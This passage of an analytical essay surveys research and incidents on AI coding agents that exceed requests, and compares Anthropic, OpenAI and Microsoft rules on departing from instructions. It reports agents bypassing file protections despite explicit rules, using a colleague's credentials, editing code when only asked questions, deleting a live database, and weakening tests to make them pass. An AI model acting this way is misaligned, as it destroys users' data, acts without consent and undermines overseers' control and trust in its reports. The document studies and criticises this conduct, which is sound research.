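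A separate set of 76 scenarios tested whether agents can work out the limits of a request for themselves. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent". These are the shares of runs with an overeager action in Claude Code:

| Model | Scope stated | Scope left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

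With GLM-4.6, removing the block that stated the scope raised overeager runs from none to 13 out of 76. When the scope is written down, an agent only has to compare each step with the text. Otherwise it has to infer the limits from the request, the files, and what the user would probably mind losing. Qu and colleagues conclude that a test that states the scope measures the wrong skill, because users rarely list what is off-limits.

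The block may also have worked as a reminder. An agent that reads a paragraph about consent might become more careful even about things the paragraph doesn't mention. Adding a version with a general warning and no details would help separate the two effects.

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where many other features varied too. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the rate of overeager actions was 14.4% when nothing indicated the limits and 2.6 points lower when the scenario stated them, which is not a significant difference. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result from them as an upper bound. One of the rates from that set was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. Stating the limits can prevent some overeager actions, but 17 points is probably far too high an estimate of the usual effect.

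Two people reviewed 50 of the runs to check the rules. They found no overeager runs that the rules had missed, but they disagreed with six of the 25 that the rules had flagged, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

The same model behaved very differently in different products. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Across all the models tested, the rates were 5.4–27.7% in the three more permissive products and 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. This caution didn't seem to reduce the amount of work done, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and the others 70–74%. (The OpenHands figures leave out some runs that timed out.)

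A follow-up benchmark reversed the ranking. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, tested the same four products with five models, in 10,000 runs. They found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of them, and OpenHands had by far the highest rate:

| Product | First benchmark, range across models | SNARE, average across models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.8% | 16.1% |
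| Gemini CLI | 10.0–16.9% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

Part of the explanation is that SNARE counts more things as overeager. The first benchmark looked for particular forbidden actions, whereas SNARE also flags a run if the agent adds or deletes any file that the task didn't call for, so a forgotten test script counts as much as a deleted password file. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents working on system tasks left unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs. If OpenHands tends to leave such files behind, that alone could move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

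SNARE also tries to provoke overreach. Its software reruns the kinds of scenario that have already led to overreach more often than others, and adds pressure such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes. One phrase it adds is "Feel free to clean up anything else", which a reasonable reader could take as permission to do more. Qu and colleagues say their figures measure how often they could elicit overeager behaviour, not how often it happens in normal use.

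Even SNARE's leading example is ambiguous. A user asked agents to move an old database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. All four products opened a configuration file and copied a live password into their output. Copying the password was careless, because the agents could have referred to it by name. But opening the file was arguably part of the task, since they had been told to reuse the configuration.

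In SNARE, the choice of product accounted for 56% of the variation that the analysis explained, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for 23%. The first benchmark also found larger differences between products than between models. Both results indicate that the software around a model matters a great deal, although a different product did worst in each benchmark. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates themselves may already be out of date.

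### Continuing real coding sessions

Models sometimes behave differently because they recognise that a test is artificial. To make its tests more realistic, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) started from 100 real Claude Code sessions in a public collection. Lim and Neo cut each session partway through and had a language model play the user from that point on. The same model also rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals and more realistic than sessions invented from scratch.

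Lim and Neo put three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) into three situations in each of the 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits. The models' average overeagerness scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the least concerning. About seven in ten audits scored 1.

But how often the models overstepped depended heavily on the situation. When the user's own login failed and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's login in 1–6 of 100 sessions. When a file they needed to edit was protected against changes, they tried to get around the protection in 87–94 of 100 sessions.

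In the third situation, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and added, "I've implemented it locally."

Some of these edits were trivial. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automatic judge about three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documents. Leaving out such edits would remove nearly half of the flagged cases, though that estimate is very rough because it comes from ten sessions. People also use questions to make requests. A developer who asks "why is this slow?" may well want a fix. But if she is still deciding whether a fix is worthwhile, she has to review or undo work she didn't ask for.

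Lim and Neo then repeated the protected-file test with an explicit project rule against changing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any session, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions, once after acknowledging the rule. The first two models seem to have treated the protection as a fault to repair until they were told it was deliberate, but Kimi K3's behaviour is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

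All three models continued work that Claude had begun, which may have affected what they did. The model that played the user and judged the results also came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Incidents outside the benchmarks

In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, who reported the incident from inside the company, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. Ji and colleagues report that the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, but nothing in its instructions enforced that limit.

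Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by its own model, Claude. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

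A more serious case occurred in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Because of these conditions, and because this was not an ordinary coding task, the rate is a poor guide to how often a developer's agent will overstep.

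These reports are valuable because they describe what agents did to real systems. But they don't show how common such actions are, since a company publishes only the cases it notices and nobody knows how many it misses.

### Sorting the cases by kind of help

Most overeager actions look at first like one of Castelfranchi and Falcone's kinds of help, but the match is rarely exact:

| What the agent did | Nearest kind of help | Problem with the label |
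|---|---|---|
| Deleted the junk and also the old passwords | Over-help | The extra destroyed something the user needed |
| Answered a question and then edited the code | Over-help | The user may have kept the decision to edit for herself |
| Finished a task with a colleague's login | Critical help | The colleague had not agreed to it |
| Deleted the wrong one of several old files | Literal help | The user got neither the action nor the result she wanted |
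| Read a password file but changed nothing | Literal help | The definitions ignore what a delegate sees along the way |

The tidied folder is the clearest example of the difficulty. Over-help leaves the delegator's plan unchanged, but losing the only copy of the passwords clearly changes it. The agent may have meant to over-help and misjudged the plan, or it may have taken "clean up" to cover everything that looked old. In the second case, it believed it was doing exactly what the user had asked, and the deletion was a failed attempt at literal help. The folder ends up empty either way, so we can't tell from the result which kind of help the agent intended.

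Castelfranchi and Falcone could set such cases aside because they were studying a delegate that understands the delegator's plan and tries to improve on its part of it. Coding agents' overeager actions seem to come in large part from misunderstanding the plan. As Ji and colleagues made the target of an instruction vaguer, the share of actions that were correct and went no further than necessary fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, while the share that affected the wrong thing rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. An agent that deletes the wrong file has guessed at something the instruction left out rather than chosen a better way to help.

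The distinction still matters for deciding what to change. If Ben throws away Anna's passport because he thought "clear my desk" included it, she needs to give him clearer instructions or get him to ask. If he knew it wasn't included but thought she would be glad to be rid of it, she needs to tell him not to throw out anything she hasn't mentioned.

A user can let an agent take initiative with her own files, but she can't authorize it to act in someone else's name. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted a user's work from a colleague's account. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, the model used the colleague's account again to do so. It was trying to put things right for the user, but nobody had asked the colleague, who was outside the relationship between user and agent and had the most reason to object.

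### Why agents overstep

Vague instructions are the best-supported cause of overeager actions, because researchers have varied the instructions while keeping everything else the same. In Ji and colleagues' tests, identifying the target mattered more than making the intention clear. Making the intention vaguer reduced the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%, a smaller drop than making the target vaguer caused. An agent can often guess what a user wants done to a file if it knows which file she means.

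Agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often when a task concerned shared systems that direct traffic or manage capacity (60–77% of runs) than when it concerned a single object, such as one file or software package (roughly 14–38%). A small change to a shared system can affect everyone who uses it, so an agent may work on the right system and still change far more than the user intended.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that agents also tend to act before reading the parts of a project that their change depends on. For example, an agent that deletes `.env.old` without reading it can't know what will be lost.

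Training is a plausible cause of overeager actions, but the evidence for it is weaker. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding models for completing tasks encourages them to act when they should hold back. Lim and Neo report that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, suspects that training on long tasks made the model too proactive. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changed the training and measured the result.

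Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two explanations for the incidents in that summer's cybersecurity tests, in addition to failures in operational security. One is motivated reasoning, which usually means arguing oneself into a conclusion one already favours. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Clearer instructions might not be enough to fix either problem, because neither is a simple misunderstanding. A model strongly driven to finish its task may find a reason why a rule doesn't apply.

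### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for users to name exactly what they want changed. A project rule can also help, as it did with two of Lim and Neo's three models. But users can only write rules against dangers they foresee, and someone who remembered that her only copy of the passwords was in `.env.old` would probably have moved it already. Automatic checks can have the same weakness. The tool Sharma and colleagues built to detect rule violations in an agent's record extracts only rules stated explicitly in the instructions, so it would miss a limit that everybody took for granted.

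Broad permission rules are too crude for some tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)* describes a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. Three categories of action (spending money, sending information and deleting things) each included both necessary and excessive actions. A rule that blocked all deletions would have stopped some of the necessary work, while a rule that allowed them all would have permitted the excessive ones. A ban on reading private data would not have had this problem, because the agent never needed to read any in this script.

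Developers can instead limit the damage. Under the scheme in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), each command needs approval before its effects become permanent, and the system can return to an earlier snapshot. Approval is based on the command's consequences, which may differ from what its text suggests. Such a system could have saved the passwords if the approver had recognised that losing them mattered. Restoring a snapshot can't undo the submission of a form to somebody else's website.

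Security researchers have mostly focused on dangers other than harmless requests that lead to unauthorised actions. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found none on access control that addressed this problem. One of those papers examined 290 public reports of misuse and concluded that users often have to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

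Ji and colleagues also recommend training agents to ask when the target is unclear and to act when it is clear. They suggest that products give agents a dedicated way to ask the user a question. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, but only 10.5% in the open-source tool OpenCode. The researchers think a difference in how the two products let agents ask questions may explain the gap, though they did not test this separately.

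Asking more questions would not necessarily make an agent more useful. Of the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked most often and overstepped in 27.0% of runs. DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode asked least often and overstepped in 46.3%, but it also did exactly the right thing more often, in 36.8% of runs compared with 21.4%. The comparison disadvantages the agent that asked more, because each question ended the run unanswered. With a real user, many of those questions would have led to the right action. But each would also have interrupted the user, and people who have to approve too many steps stop reading what they approve.

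An agent can avoid some of this by finding out what it can for itself and asking only about the rest. In the tidied folder, it doesn't need to ask about the two junk files or the project notes, which are obviously not rubbish. It only needs to ask about `.env.old`, based on the file's name or, if it has permission to look inside, its contents. It can delete the two junk files while it waits for an answer.

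## AI developers' rules on departing from a request

How freely an AI assistant interprets a request depends partly on how its developer trained it, and several developers publish descriptions of the behaviour they aim for. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It covers the company's general-purpose models but not some of its specialised models. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revises often, including in October 2025.

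Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and invited comments. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

### How to read a request

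Anthropic wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix a Python program presumably wants it to stay in Python. Claude should also stay within what the user has asked for and authorised. If it thinks she is making a mistake about something that is hers to decide, it should tell her and then respect her decision.

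OpenAI asks its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents often have to fill in missing details, and should carefully control their real-world effects when they do. OpenAI warns, for example, that an assistant might misunderstand "clean up my desktop" and delete every file. Its agents should keep to an agreed scope, prefer reversible steps, and tell the user about side effects. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly point this out and let the user choose.

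Anthropic and OpenAI give very similar advice but organise it differently. Anthropic generally prefers to develop Claude's judgement rather than give it strict rules. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and its models should obey users and developers unless a request falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a more limited answer.

Microsoft puts more emphasis on control, and its draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that a model also may not hide its reasoning. These priorities determine what a model should do when a task conflicts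 with human control, but not how liberally it should interpret a request such as "clean up my desktop".

### Doing something other than what the user asked

Anthropic says that when Claude won't do all of a task, it may help with part of it or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. It should not do something different unless the user asks for that. It should be open about declining, although it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It must not hand over deliberately weaker work while implying that this is its best. OpenAI likewise requires its models to help as well as they can or make clear where they are falling short.

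Taken strictly, the rule about substitution would forbid much critical help. If Anna's 9:00 train is cancelled while she is on a plane, Claude could message her about the 8:30 but not book it. However, the rule is part of Anthropic's guidance on declining requests, so it seems mainly aimed at an assistant that dislikes a task and quietly does another one. Here the assistant has no objection to what Anna wants. Booking the 8:30 would then fit Anthropic's advice to consider underlying goals, especially if the ticket is refundable.

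### A failing test

Programmers write tests, short programs that check whether other code works. Suppose Maya maintains an online shop's refund system. One test checks that a customer who paid for a €40 lamp with €30 in cash and a €10 voucher gets €30 back. The system pays out €40, so the test fails. Maya asks an AI assistant to make the test pass, and the easiest way to do this is to edit the test so that it accepts any amount.

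Maya's request ordinarily means that the assistant should correct the refund system. Weakening the test is neither literal nor critical help, because it doesn't produce the result that matters to her. If she had delegated only a passing test, the assistant would have achieved that result but defeated her higher goal of paying the right refunds, as in the case of booking Anna on a 9:00 train that will arrive too late.

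Anthropic directly addresses failing tests, saying that if Claude can't find a legitimate way to do what the user asked, it should say so rather than force the test to pass. OpenAI's models should do the same because they are meant to follow the spirit of the request. Maya would also need to know about any change to the test, since it is a side effect of the work.

Microsoft's rule applies most clearly if a test counts as one of the rules that a model may not work around. Maya uses the test to check the model's work, though it isn't an instruction to the model. An assistant that loosens the test to finish the task puts finishing above her control of the task, so Microsoft's order of priorities probably forbids this too.

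The case is harder if the test is wrong. Suppose the shop decided last week to refund vouchers in cash, so the correct refund is now €40, but nobody updated the test. If the assistant changes the refund system, as Maya expects, the test will pass and customers will lose €10. If it changes the test instead, both the test and the refunds will be right. Changing the test would be critical help, provided Maya had meant the assistant to change the refund system.

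A record of the changes would look almost the same if the assistant had cheated. The assistant might also have misread the new policy, which could apply only to customers in one country. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, it should therefore tell Maya what it has found before it treats the test as out of date. It could prepare the change so that she only has to read a few lines and accept or reject them.

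Maya might also know that the test is right and ask the assistant to switch it off for an hour because she is about to give a demonstration. The assistant may warn her that the refunds are still wrong, but switching off the test is literal help in this case. The decision is hers, assuming no real customer will get a refund during that hour.

### Which kinds of help the rules allow

None of the three companies sorts help as Castelfranchi and Falcone do. Applied to Maya's original request, Anthropic's and OpenAI's general rules seem to have these consequences:

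| What the assistant does | Kind of help | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the refund system | Literal help | Permitted | Permitted |
| Corrects it for some vouchers but not others | Sub-help | Must tell her | Must tell her |
| Also rewrites the code for invoices | Over-help | Needs her agreement, though it may point out a fault | Needs her agreement if it is outside the agreed scope |
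| Updates an out-of-date test and leaves the refund system alone | Critical help | Should raise the problem with her | Should raise the problem with her |
| Leaves the test failing to delay a launch that it thinks will hurt the shop | Hyper-critical help | Forbidden if it hides this, but it may openly decline | Normally forbidden, even if it declines openly |
| Weakens a correct test and says nothing | Not help in the theory's sense | Forbidden | Forbidden |

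The two companies differ most on hyper-critical help. Anthropic lets Claude decline work it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, so long as Claude doesn't deceive anyone or resist correction. OpenAI's models have less room to object because they must obey except in specific cases, which are unlikely to include a badly timed launch.

Microsoft's reported priorities are compatible with literal help and with sub-help, since a model may fail at part of a task. They count against over-help or critical help that reduces the user's control. An assistant that concealed either kind of help would probably also break the ban on hiding its reasoning. Hyper-critical help is the hardest to reconcile with the draft, because the model would put its own view of Maya's interests above her decision.

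### When the user is not the only delegator

In the theory of delegation, Ben acts on Anna's request, but an AI assistant usually has more people to answer to. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists Claude's "principals" as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic may also give Claude more detailed guidelines on subjects like medical advice or connections to other software. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution. OpenAI has a similar order, which it calls the Chain of Command, and it calls operators developers.

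Suppose Maya's company has instructed its coding assistant never to edit a test, and she asks it to switch one off before her demonstration. In a two-party theory, switching off the test is literal help, but under OpenAI's Chain of Command the company's instruction outranks hers. Claude should normally follow the company too, if the restriction has a plausible business reason. It should still tell Maya that it can't do this, so that she can switch off the test herself or ask somebody who has permission.

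The same action can therefore be a different kind of help for each delegator. For example, a railway company might tell its booking assistant to sell only the company's own trains. Anna asks the assistant for the fastest way to Milan, and a rival's train is half an hour quicker. If the assistant books the railway's fastest train, it gives the railway literal help, but Anna gets less than she asked for. If it also leaves her believing that no faster train exists, she won't know to look elsewhere.

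Cantucci and Falcone's museum robot had a mild version of this conflict because it served both curators and visitors. But a railway selling tickets has less reason than a museum to assume that its aims match its users'.

### Whether models follow the rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divided the rules into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each, such as a student asking for encouragement after failing an exam. A language model then judged whether each response followed the relevant statement. When a company's own model both wrote and judged the responses, 81.6% complied for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

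The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad responses, so these shares don't estimate how often the models broke the rules in ordinary use. They tested Claude against Anthropic's 2023 principles, and Google's models against the 2022 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are several generations old.

One of their examples is more informative than the scores. OpenAI had told its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only a disclaimer and generic safety advice. In an emergency, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, the explanation would have helped prevent the harm the rule was about, so the judges had followed the rule's wording at the expense of its purpose.

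This matters especially for critical help, because a judge that checks only the wording will count a useful departure as a failure. A low score may therefore mean either that a model disobeyed the rule or that it interpreted the rule better than the judge did. Ahmed and colleagues add that developers increasingly use written rules to reward models during training. An overly literal judge could then train models to be overly literal too.

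Developers also disagree about what a good refusal looks like. OpenAI's rule at the time was that a model should apologise briefly and say plainly that it couldn't help, without preaching. Claude did badly on this rule because many of its refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgemental. Some of that commentary might help a person who wants to know how to change her request, so a refusal can fail one company's test because it is more informative.

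Evidence from 2026 is closer to Maya's case. In Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 sometimes got around a file's protection despite an explicit rule against doing so, though the rule came from the project rather than from Kimi K3's developer.

Anthropic has had a similar problem with Claude. Its constitution warns Claude against motivated reasoning that would let it finish a task by cheating, or by deciding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Later in the year, Anthropic gave motivated reasoning as one explanation for the incidents in that summer's cybersecurity tests. The warning, and training Claude on it, had evidently not been enough. Rules that rely on judgement are particularly vulnerable to this, because a model biased towards finishing uses the same judgement to decide whether it is cheating.

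### Serving the goal or keeping to the decision

The developers' rules are also part of a wider dispute about what AI assistants should be. Some researchers want an assistant to understand a person's ultimate goal and act on it, even if she has asked for something else. Others want it to leave human decisions alone, including mistaken ones.

Mirsky, who argues for intelligent disobedience, gives an example that involves no physical danger. In 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and OpenAI responded by adding checks for flattery before it released new models. Mirsky considers a model less obedient if it stops flattering its users, because it ignores their implicit wish to hear that they are right. A person who asks for comments on a business plan may enjoy the praise, but she presumably wants to know whether the plan will work. (Ahmed and colleagues note that the flattery was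 also contrary to OpenAI's published rules, so in this case disobeying the user's implicit wish would have meant obeying the developer.)

The example supports giving honest information more than it supports taking action. Someone who wants people to make their own decisions can agree that an assistant should criticise the plan, but still object if it emails the bank to withdraw her loan application. Anthropic and OpenAI both make roughly this distinction in their rules, where they tell a model to raise its concern and then respect the user's choice.

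A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Claude's new constitution* makes a different argument for obedience. If a developer tries only to make a system follow current instructions, any failure to cooperate clearly shows that something has gone wrong. But when a system has deliberately been given complicated goals of its own, a refusal might be a dangerous fault or what the developer intended. People who want to show that AI development should stop would then lose one of the few pieces of evidence that everybody could agree on.

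This argument holds even if 99 refusals in 100 are sensible, because the sensible ones make it harder to recognise the one that isn't. But Anthropic's rules allow Claude to decline openly, not to secretly substitute another task or sabotage the one it has, so a secret departure is still evidence of a fault if somebody detects it. People can no longer treat an open refusal as evidence of a fault, but a system that meant to cause harm would probably not announce its objections.

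Strict obedience also has problems, since somebody still has to decide what an instruction means. An assistant that weakens Maya's test can point to her exact words. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, accepts that a model has to follow the spirit of its rules for the system to work well, but worries about where this leads as models become more capable. He compares it to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots that must protect individual people eventually reason their way to guiding humanity as a whole, through steps that can each look like a faithful reading of the rule before it.

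One could limit that danger by allowing a liberal reading only when it leads to a small action that a person can see and reverse. If the assistant corrects the refund system and explains the change, Maya can undo it in a minute. If it reasons from "make this test pass" to protecting the shop's customers, and from there to blocking the launch, it has made a decision she never delegated. The two sides would still disagree about emergencies, when there is no time to show anyone the action first, and about how far to trust an assistant's account of its own reasons, which depends on evidence as much as on values.

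### How much the 1990s theory anticipated

Castelfranchi and Falcone anticipated much of this. They expected more capable agents to be less passively obedient, and saw that a well-meaning delegate can come into conflict with the person it is helping. Their categories also separate problems that people tend to confuse when they complain that an AI "didn't do what I said". Rewriting the invoice code and updating an out-of-date test both exceed Maya's request, but only the first adds work that she may not want.

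The resemblance between their categories and the developers' rules is not evidence of influence, because anyone who writes rules for an assistant will soon have to decide whether it may do more than the user asked. The influence is easier to trace in robotics, because Falcone helped apply the categories in the museum experiments. Mirsky's article cites another early project, Electric Elves, as an example of an agent that acted without waiting for its user's approval.

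The theory also assumes that the delegate is trying to help. Many people in this dispute wouldn't take that for granted, and developers can't yet either, because they have no reliable way to confirm what goals training has given a model. The LessWrong commenter prefers an obedient system less because an AI might misjudge Maya's interests than because it might not be working for her at all.

Published rules don't create entitlement either, because entitlement requires common knowledge between delegator and delegate. A developer can train a model on a document that describes when the model may take the initiative, but few users will have read that document. An action that the developer considers normal can therefore astonish Maya. A short agreement at the start of a job ("you may edit the code but not the tests") comes closer to creating entitlement than a long public document does.

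The scale of AI delegation is also new. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request as Maya. In 900 cases the code is wrong, in 80 the test is out of date, and in 20 the person wants the test switched off. A human colleague could learn what one of these people usually means, but the developer has to choose a general rule in advance. If the rule is "always change the code", the model will damage 80 programs that worked. If it is "change whichever is easier", the model may disable hundreds of useful tests. "Correct the code, but speak up if the test looks out of date" suits almost everyone, and the 20 who want the test switched off can say so.

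A developer can also change the habits of every copy of the delegate in a day, so past dealings are a less reliable basis for entitlement than they are between Anna and Ben. Maya might spend months learning that her assistant always mentions an out-of-date test before editing it. If the next version of the model edits such tests first and mentions them afterwards, what she learned will mislead her and everyone else who upgrades.
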